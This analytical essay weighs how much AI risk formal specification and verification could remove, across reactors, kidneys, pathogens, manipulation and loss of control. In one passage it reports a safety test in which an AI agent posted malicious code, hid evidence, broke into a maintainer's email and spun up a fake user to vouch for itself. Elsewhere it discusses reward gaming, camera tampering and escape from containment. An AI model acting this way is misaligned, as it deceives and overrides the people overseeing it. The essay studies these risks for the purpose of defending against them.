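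In *Wisdom and Machines*, a mostly admiring review, Angus (1979) complained that the book never explains what judgement is. Without that explanation, it is difficult to tell which decisions need judgement. Angus gives a good example of where calculation stops. Nobody can add apples to oranges until somebody decides to count both as pieces of fruit, and arithmetic can't make that decision. Analysts face a harder version of the same problem when they combine deaths and dollars in a single total.

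The most influential version of this argument about AI comes from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, notes that trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try many messages and keep those that win votes. It can't use this method to help voters work out which candidate would bring about the society they want, because nobody can score the attempts. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime. He expects AI to advance measurable goals faster than other goals, until the measurable ones largely determine what happens in the world. The persuasion experiments are consistent with this worry, since training models to change people's opinions made the models less accurate.

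Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a related complaint in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that they regard training on human ratings as a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping. Christiano thinks better graders will help only for the next few model generations, according to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, an interview. A model cannot flatter a formal checker, but it can still exploit whatever the specification leaves out.

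Catalini and colleagues make an economic version of this argument, observing that the first popular AI products produced things people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. As AI takes on longer tasks with higher stakes, they expect competition to push firms to use unchecked output. They also think AI keeps turning unmeasured things into data, so a task that can't be measured today may be measurable in a few years. This weakens any claim that particular decisions can never be specified.

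### One large decision or many small ones

People usually picture a consequential decision as a single dramatic choice. But if somebody makes n similar decisions, each with a probability p of a serious error that does harm h, the expected harm is

n × p × h.

Repeated small decisions can do as much expected harm as a single dramatic one, and they are often easier to specify. A system that makes 10 million decisions a year and kills someone in one of every 100,000 causes about 100 deaths a year. A single decision with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people also has an expected toll of 100 deaths. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, mostly through small mistakes about speed, distance and attention. Counting only dramatic decisions therefore makes formal checking look less useful than it is.

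A skeptic can reply that people notice repeated errors and correct them, whereas no one can redo a war. This reply is strong when the errors occur slowly, but weaker for software, which can make the same mistake everywhere it runs at once, as Balancer's did on nine blockchains.

The skeptic can also argue that the small decisions inherit their stakes from a large one. Raising all 5.5 million French housing benefits by €1 a month would cost €66 million a year, and no program can determine whether a minister should do it. But carrying out the decision has stakes of its own. The error in the housing decree's misprinted amount was far larger than the differences most politicians would ever argue about.

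The occupational data are weak evidence on this question. Executives had the lowest average trainability of the seven seniority levels, but the pattern is different if pay is a guide to stakes. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found average scores of 34.2 for the worst-paid tenth of jobs, 42.7 for the eighth tenth and 39.0 for the best-paid tenth. Using these scores to show that high stakes make tasks harder to specify would also be partly circular, because the scoring model was instructed to take the occupation into account. Drafting a letter, for example, was meant to get a different score for a legal secretary, whose letters are routine, than for a chief executive, whose letters are "high-stakes strategic communications".

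### Reactors, aircraft and kidneys

Some of the most consequential decisions have very good specifications. A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts it down when a measured quantity, such as pressure or coolant flow, leaves its permitted range. Around 1990, before the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario could start up, engineers checked its shutdown software against tables that gave the required output for every range of inputs. Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a set distance apart, typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising altitude. A program can check this from the aircraft's positions.

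The skeptic's best answer is Three Mile Island. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as specified. The operators did not know that a valve was stuck open and then cut back the emergency cooling, which was part of the reason the core melted. Nobody had specified what to do in that situation. The conflicting instructions over Überlingen were a similar case.

These accidents show where the danger was on those days, but not that the specified part was unimportant, because a shutdown that works leaves no accident to investigate. Without automatic shutdown in reactors, the list of nuclear accidents would presumably be longer and include many failures that a simple rule could have prevented.

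High stakes can also be the reason a specification exists, because nobody would pay for years of work on specifying trivial software. People have also reorganized activities to make them easier to specify, for example by assigning aircraft to routes and altitudes. Afterwards the work looks routine, and people easily forget that it ever needed much judgement.

In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which patients would get one of the few places for dialysis, considering things like their income, their children and whether they went to church. Today the United States uses a points formula to rank patients waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor. A program can check that ranking, even though the decision is still a matter of life and death.

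The objection that a formula only hides the judgement is partly right. Many American hospitals used to estimate kidney function with an equation that rated Black patients' kidneys as healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result, so Black patients often joined the transplant waiting list later. The transplant network banned the practice in 2022 and then corrected people's waiting times. A checker would have confirmed every faulty ranking. But the written equation also gave people a basis for challenging a computer's decision, which Weizenbaum had worried they would lack. The same bias would have been much harder to prove in a committee's decisions.

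### Which features defeat a specification

Of the four features of consequential decisions that the argument treats as equal obstacles to specification, being one-off is a surprisingly minor one. The walking tour of South Korean bars and the classification of finite simple groups were one-off problems with excellent specifications. A one-off decision leaves no chance to learn from a sample, as Tan's Type B steps do, or from an earlier failure. This makes a mistake in the specification more dangerous, but it doesn't make the specification harder to write.

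Novelty mostly makes requirements hard to foresee, rather than hard to write down. People were able to write the requirements that were missing on the Iberian grid and at Balancer, but only after the losses. This is only a partial defence of formal methods, because a requirement can't protect anyone if nobody thinks of it in time.

Disagreement about aims is more serious. Each side can usually specify what it wants. A checker can apply both specifications and calculate which disagreements affect the answer, as it could for the discount rate in the carbon example. But better mathematics won't get Boston parents who want different school times to accept the same specification.

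A task can be formally specified even when its outcome depends on other people's reactions. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, a certificate covers every reaction the opponent could have. Specification becomes much harder when nobody can list the possible reactions, or when the best result depends on trust. A government deciding whether to disarm has both problems, and its ministers may also disagree about what they want.

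### Ruling out the worst

People may be able to specify some results a decision must never have, even when nobody can specify a good decision. For example, no one can write down what makes a good strategy in a nuclear crisis, but engineers can build a launch system that works only when two officers enter separate codes, and can test it without any theory of strategy. Such a lock would stop a model like those in Payne's wargames from launching anything by itself, however bad its judgement.

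The model might still persuade the officers to enter the codes. To rule that out, a gatekeeper would need a model of people that predicts which messages could persuade the officers. This is the skeptic's strongest point, because it applies to almost any limit that a person can lift.

A recent incident shows how much limits can achieve without such a model. Field reports Christiano's account of a 2026 safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request.

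A gatekeeper could have blocked the break-in by refusing any login without valid credentials, and the fake user by allowing the agent only one account. Both rules can be written without reference to psychology. The lies are harder to block, because a gatekeeper that stopped all messages to people would also stop the agent from asking the maintainer an honest question. That restriction would matter little for a task like controlling a reactor, but it would make advising a government impossible, since the advice is a message to people.

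Christiano himself was fairly optimistic in 2019 about ruling out the most obvious disasters. In the comments on his essay, he suggested that developers could probably avoid building systems that kill people by training them to do things that would look acceptable on video. He added that this was not the important or interesting part of specifying an objective. (He was setting aside the separate danger that an AI acquires goals other than the ones it was trained on.)

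Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that it would be so easy, quoting Christiano's earlier warning that a system could tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that most ways of doing so would involve stages where a weaker AI could spot signs of tampering, though he expected this defence to fail eventually.

Christiano's proposal depends on predicting how people would rate a video, so it is not a formal specification. His answer weakens the skeptic's case by allowing that people might rule out killing without specifying everything they value. But it also strengthens that case by suggesting that people could do this and still lose control of where society is going, in ways too complicated for anyone to see on a screen.

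### Eight tasks on a grid

The grid below sorts eight tasks by what one decision could do and by how much of the requirement people can specify.

| | Largely formalizable | Partly formalizable | Barely formalizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High stakes in one decision** | Shutting down a reactor; keeping aircraft apart | Running a national power grid; planning a vaccine rollout | Choosing a strategy in a nuclear crisis |
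| **Low stakes in one decision** | Calculating one family's housing benefit | Changing lanes on a motorway | Discussing politics with one voter |

Reactor shutdown and aircraft separation depend on measured quantities with agreed limits, although the proofs about ACAS X had to assume how pilots would respond. A grid operator can check its schedule against every listed failure, but people have to decide which failures to list and how bad a power cut is. A program can check the deliveries and bookings in a vaccine rollout but can't choose who gets vaccinated first. A nuclear crisis has no complete list of moves and no agreed values for the outcomes.

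In the lower row, French housing benefits can be written as code with only rare conflicts. Lane changes involve exact rules about distance, but also vague legal terms and other drivers. An experimenter can measure how much a chatbot shifts average opinion, but no checker can determine whether it changed a particular voter's mind by fair means.

If we count the stakes over a whole year instead of for one decision, the whole lower row moves up. The benefits total billions of euros, driving kills people every day, and enough political conversations could decide an election. This adds one high-stakes task to each column, so adding up small decisions favours neither side as much as it first seemed to.

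The grid refutes the claim that no consequential decision can be specified. It doesn't show how common each combination is, because the tasks were hand-picked. Measuring whether higher-stakes decisions tend to be harder to specify would require a random sample of decisions, with stakes and specification rated separately, and nobody seems to have done this. Higher-stakes decisions are still likely to be somewhat harder to specify, because a decision that affects more people usually affects more who disagree about it and can react to it. High stakes also give people a reason to pay for a specification, which would weaken this tendency.

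The claim that the most consequential decisions are the hardest to specify is most defensible when it is about the risk that remains after people have formalized what they can. Suppose a field has 100 units of risk, 70 in parts that people can specify and 30 in the rest. If formal checking removes nine-tenths of the 70, then 7 of those units remain and the total falls to 37. The skeptic is right that most of the remaining risk, about 81%, lies outside the specification, but most of the original risk lay inside it, and the field is now much safer.

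That comparison assumes people use the system as much as before. If the proofs make them confident enough to give it more work, both the specified and unspecified risks grow. In this example, the total returns to 100 when they use the system about 2.7 times as much.

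## Estimates of how much AI risk lies beyond formal specification

Nobody has measured how much of the risk from advanced AI could be formally specified. It would be hard to measure now, because the worst outcomes people fear haven't happened. The only evidence is the judgement of a few researchers, several of whom build or fund the methods they are judging. None has a track record on this question, so their reasons matter more than how confident they are.

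### What proponents claim

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro make the boldest claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023), that the only way to guarantee safe and controlled artificial general intelligence is to build it so that it provably satisfies requirements people have specified. They expected this to become feasible soon because AI would do much of the proving.

Omohundro later defended the claim in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He thinks a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit every weakness. For example, human attackers may never notice one flaw in a million lines of a bank's code, but an AI can read every line. He doesn't think proofs make safety easy. The argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on optimism about how much people can specify. However,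 it shows at most that safety requires proofs, and a system with a proof could still be unsafe.

In the same comment Omohundro went much further, writing that an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved just as well. That is hard to believe, because people want speeches, therapy and advice about whether to disarm, and a formal statement of any of these would probably have low fidelity. In another discussion about self-driving cars, he agreed that AI systems and the society around them are harder to verify than software and chips.

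Nora Ammann makes the more modest claim that guaranteed safe AI suits problems that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as running power grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular people do. The behavior of large groups can be easier to predict. A grid operator can predict a city's demand for electricity without knowing when anyone will boil a kettle, but can't predict whether one employee will take a bribe.

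Ammann also sets an upper limit on how capable the AI can be. The approach is for systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm but couldn't discover and exploit new physics just by calculating. An AI above that limit might act in ways that the world model leaves out.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), an essay by a proponent, is more modest still. It warns that a specification of human values, or even of mechanical engineering, would have gaps that a strong optimiser could exploit, and it treats verification as one layer of defence whose holes other layers have to cover. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, similarly has the verifier check the answer and a person check the question, because knowing what we want may be the part we can't delegate.

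Proponents do not share a single estimate that can be compared with the skeptics'. Omohundro's broadest claim covers every problem people want solved, while the Swiss cheese version covers mostly software.

### ARIA's change of course

The British agency ARIA has had to decide where to spend money on these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme initially aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

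In November 2025 ARIA stopped a funding round for teams that would have developed specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. He had already told colleagues that the round would more likely than not select no teams.

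In May 2026 Ammann, by then the director, published a new plan. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI went instead to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. This reflected confidence in AI's ability to prove things. The plan also gave the programme a more modest goal. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once used dedicated wires and now run over the internet.

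The plan ends with a list of 39 possible applications. Fifteen concern software or computer hardware, such as cryptographic libraries and processors. Others include medical devices, vaccine supply chains, airspace management, climate prediction and clinical trials. None concerns persuasion, diplomacy or military strategy. A few, such as planning research and deciding which patients to treat first, are close to the kinds of judgement described earlier as hard to specify. The programme hopes to model these, but their inclusion isn't evidence that anyone can.

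Ammann also leaves open whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A gatekeeper can check a proof even if the AI that wrote it is untrustworthy. But steerability still matters because people will also use AI to help draft specifications and world models, and a subtle mistake in those could get past a perfect checker.

### What skeptics doubt

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification is one of the two main critiques that Ammann answers. Dickson argues that any proof about the physical world is a proof about a simplified model of it. For example, engineers had a guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

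He adds that a model is useless without detailed data about the starting conditions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that loose bounds, like the one in its temperature example, require much less data. This reply is good for physical quantities but weaker for a conversation, where nobody knows a useful limit on what the other person might do next.

Dickson also expects AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications, which are harder. He thinks AI would already be dangerous by the time it could produce them. Two years later, the first prediction looks fairly accurate. AI agents have produced formal proofs of enormous theorems, while the AI models tested in Verus-SpecGym often wrote faulty specifications even for programming problems, which are far simpler than anything involving people.

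In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that proving an AI safe relative to a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers over-claim. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software testing tool with about a million users. He attended the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI paper was drafted and turned down an offer to be a co-author.

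He is happy for AI to write verified software wherever it works best. But he doubts that it will beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, which presumably include recognising pedestrians. People will keep using machine learning for those tasks, and somebody will have to deal with the risks.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that advocates of guaranteed safe AI point to closed, well-understood problems when arguing that it is feasible, but to the urgent need for guarantees against near-future AI when arguing that it matters. He grants that these are often different advocates. Even so, an estimate is worthless if it takes its success rate from power grids and its stakes from superintelligence, so I think any estimate has to answer this objection.

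Rohin Shah asked how much economically valuable work would remain under the uniqueness rule, but nobody in the discussion of Ammann's post gave a figure. The occupational index comes closest to measuring this. Its verification scores suggest that the fraction is well below half, though they don't account for uniqueness.

Even a good answer to Shah wouldn't give the fraction of risk that lies beyond formal specification, because that also depends on how people do the work gatekeepers can't handle. Suppose gatekeepers can handle 20% of the work. If people use unchecked AI for the other 80%, most of the danger probably remains. If they leave that 80% to humans and weaker AI, most of the danger from the powerful AI goes away, but so does most of its economic value. Competition would push companies toward the first option.

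### A bet about a lock

Hatfield-Dodds has staked money on part of this disagreement. *Provably Safe AI* (2024), which summarises a discussion between Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, lists projects that would advance the field. One is a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that this would fail, and a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper accepted. The terms are:

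- Hatfield-Dodds wins if, at the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design for a lock that nobody can pick mechanically, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three matching copies.
- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds and loses if credible attempts fail.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each side gives half its stake to charity.

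The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. The team that runs the LessWrong forum settles disputes.

Ignoring the charity option, the bet breaks even at these odds if the lock has a 1 in 11 chance of success, or about 9%. The other party did not concede, but later said their estimate had fallen below 10% because they had expected at least one relevant physical project to start within six months and none had. The first deadline is now weeks away, and Hatfield-Dodds looks likely to win.

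He also wins if nobody tries, so a win on those terms would be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible. It would be better evidence of how slowly this work moves from software to physical objects, even with willing proponents and a fairly small project.

The discussion also showed how hard it is to specify "pick". One person asked about a robot arm that takes the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket, and another about a fake key with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts. Omohundro responded to the fake key by suggesting a change to the lock. Ordinary locks read the key and check it in the same place, which lets a lockpicker feel which parts are right. If a separate part, out of the attacker's reach, did the checking, probing would reveal nothing. The lock would then be harder to pick and easier to reason about.

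### Software attacks

Formal verification has its best record against software attacks. In the 2010s the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, which built vehicle software from verified components. One was seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof that its code matches its specification. According to Ammann, these components withstood sustained attempts by experts to break into real systems, including a helicopter.

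The main obstacle to formal verification was the labor it took. The seL4 microkernel has roughly 9,000 lines of code, and its original proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. At the same rate, a system with 10 million lines would take about 22,000 person-years. AI could remove much of that labor, as it has in mathematics. For a web browser, people would still have to settle for partial specifications, such as a requirement that a web page can't read files on the user's computer.

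Every such proof also rests on assumptions about the hardware. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain rows of a memory chip over and over until the electrical disturbance changes the data in neighbouring rows. A proof that no program can write to another program's memory usually assumes that reading one row doesn't change the others.

Cryptography has produced many failures of this kind. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* with a background in the field warns that researchers often prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof was wrong, or that it used the wrong definition of security. The assumptions can fail too. A typical proof has the form

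if problem P is too hard for anyone to solve, then nobody can break this scheme.

Usually nobody has proved that P is hard. People believe it because many experts have tried to solve it and failed.

AI has now weakened some of that evidence. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, and they see no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the newer US post-quantum standards. If a verified library uses one of the affected algorithms, the proof that it meets its specification is still valid, but an attacker may be able to break the algorithm specified.

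An attacker can also bypass the software by asking an employee for a password. So proofs can't cover every software attack, but they could plausibly cover a large share, and nearly everyone in this debate wants more proofs. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* mentions a researcher working on controlling untrustworthy AI, whose plans relied heavily on SSH, a standard program for logging in to remote computers. The researcher simply asked for someone to make sure that SSH isn't broken.

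### Engineered pathogens

Smallpox now exists only in two highly secure facilities, but anyone can read its genome online. Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* points out that scientists recreated its relative horsepox from synthetic DNA in 2017. This makes DNA synthesis machines an obvious place for a gatekeeper, and people have debated at length what it would have to check.

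Hatfield-Dodds read Tegmark and Omohundro as proposing to prove that each DNA sequence is safe for humans. He said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what all the DNA in the human body does. Dickson similarly argued that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire body, molecule by molecule.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed this. A biosafety board would draw up a list of safe sequences, and the gatekeeper would check only that

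requested sequence ∈ approved list

where ∈ means "is on". A program can check this perfectly, with no biology at all. The biology is in the list, and experts remain responsible for it.

This answers the objection about feasibility, but it limits what the machine can do. DNA has four letters, so there are 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible sequences of 200 letters, and the list can contain almost none of them. Biologists constantly need new sequences, and the board would have to review each one. It would also have to consider whether someone could join several harmless pieces into a harmful one. Hatfield-Dodds suggests the exercise of writing a specification for a biology lab that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his work on gene editing.

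Ammann proposes a rule that falls between a list and a simulation of the human body. To show that a virus can't infect a human, one would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, this would take 90,000 comparisons, each confined to a tiny patch of cell membrane. The test is deliberately too strict, and Ammann accepts that it would reject some useful gene therapies.

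The rule may also be too lenient. A test of single pairs might miss viruses that use several proteins together to enter a cell, as herpes viruses do. A virus that destroyed crops would pass, because the rule covers only human infection. Ammann presents the idea as a sketch and says it is too hard for current methods.

The list is the only one of these proposals that people could enforce soon. How much risk it removes depends mostly on how many machines have the gatekeeper, because a determined attacker needs only one without it. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. Ammann's answer is cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, so weaknesses in cryptography could matter here too.

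### Manipulation

The proponents have the least to offer against manipulation. Ammann's one-bit limit might protect people from an AI that could exploit their psychology, but not from the chatbots they already talk to every day.

The commenter with a background in cryptography explains why a specification is so hard to write. Suppose you live in an impregnable fortress, and an AI gives you a philosophical argument that is wrong but so convincing that you adopt its goals in place of your own. A formal rule protecting your property rights by forbidding anyone to take things without the owner's consent would still be satisfied, because you consented. To rule this out, somebody would have to define what it means to subvert a person, and the commenter doubts that anyone can do so without first saying what a person's goals are.

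Partial specifications can help in limited ways. A program could require every automated account to carry a label, which would make it harder for an AI to pose as a crowd of ordinary voters but wouldn't stop a labelled AI from misleading real ones.

### Loss of control

The remaining fear is that an AI will pursue its own goals and people won't be able to stop it. Omohundro wants to avoid this by giving powerful AI no goals and no freedom to act, so that it only solves formal problems. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable because somebody will turn the AI into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly asks it which action a robot should take next and sends the answer to the robot.

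Omohundro says this danger would be easier to manage if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres that governments could regulate, but that small models are becoming capable too. He therefore wants infrastructure that no AI can subvert, whoever is running it.

Ammann would contain the AI without trying to change its goals. Some of the necessary rules are easy to state. If a model's files take up a terabyte and verified hardware lets no more than a gigabyte a day leave the building, the model would need about a thousand days to copy itself out, whatever its goals. The limit would suit a research model with few users, but perhaps not a popular service, which might send out more than a gigabyte a day in ordinary answers. Ammann also suggests that rival countries could prove to each other that a data centre had not exceeded an agreed amount of computing, without revealing what it was working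 on.

Other parts of the problem are hard to specify. If an AI writes the code that trains its successor, a checker can confirm that the code runs without errors, but nobody can write down which training code produces a trustworthy model. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* accepts that a sufficiently superhuman AI could probably escape even a verified container, for example by using timing to send signals. It bets that AI will become superhuman at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, which would leave a period when containers are useful.

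These protections shield people only from AI that somebody has chosen to contain. ARIA's retreat from seeking international agreement is a bad sign for whether people will make that choice, and the retreat has nothing to do with what mathematics can express.

### Adding up the threats

An overall estimate needs two numbers for each threat: its share of the total risk, s, and the part of it that formal methods would remove, c. The part of all AI risk that formal methods cover is then

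s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃ + s₄c₄.

The table does this for an imaginary proponent and an imaginary skeptic. All the numbers are invented, and none of the people above has endorsed them.

| Threat | Proponent: share of risk | Proponent: part covered | Skeptic: share of risk | Skeptic: part covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | 30% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Engineered pathogens | 20% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
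| Manipulation | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Loss of control | 40% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| **All threats** | 100% | **63%** | 100% | **12%** |

The proponent concludes that 37% of the risk lies beyond formal methods, and the skeptic concludes that 88% does. They differ mainly because the skeptic thinks formal methods cover less of each risk. If the proponent adopts the skeptic's shares of risk, the covered part falls only from 63% to 56%. If the proponent keeps the original shares but adopts the skeptic's coverage estimates, it falls to 16%. Loss of control accounts for nearly half of that drop.

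The ranking could change with other numbers, but the shares can only matter so much, because the total is a weighted average and can't exceed the highest figure in the "part covered" column. The skeptic's total couldn't exceed 40% even if every AI risk were a software attack. So people who want to settle this disagreement should argue less about which threat is biggest and more about what a proof would do against each one.

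The figure for loss of control also combines two judgements: how much of the danger specifications could rule out if everyone used them, and how much of powerful AI will operate under them. If the proponent puts these at 80% and 75%, specifications cover 60% of this threat. If the skeptic puts them at 25% and 20%, they cover 5%. Lowering only the proponent's figure for use to 20% reduces coverage to 16%, while lowering only the figure for specification to 25% reduces it to about 19%. In this example, doubts about whether companies and governments will use gatekeepers reduce the estimate slightly more than doubts about what people can specify.

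The threats also aren't separate, as adding them together assumes. Suppose an AI can steal from a bank only if it both breaks into the computers and persuades an employee to approve the transfer. Blocking 80% of break-ins would then prevent about 80% of the thefts, even if nothing stopped the AI from persuading employees. But if either method is enough by itself, an AI that can't break in will try persuasion instead, and blocking break-ins may prevent hardly any thefts. A capable attacker looks for the easiest method, which is a reason to lower both totals. Engineers can sometimes prevent either method from being enough by requiring both a valid login and an employee's approval for every large transfer.
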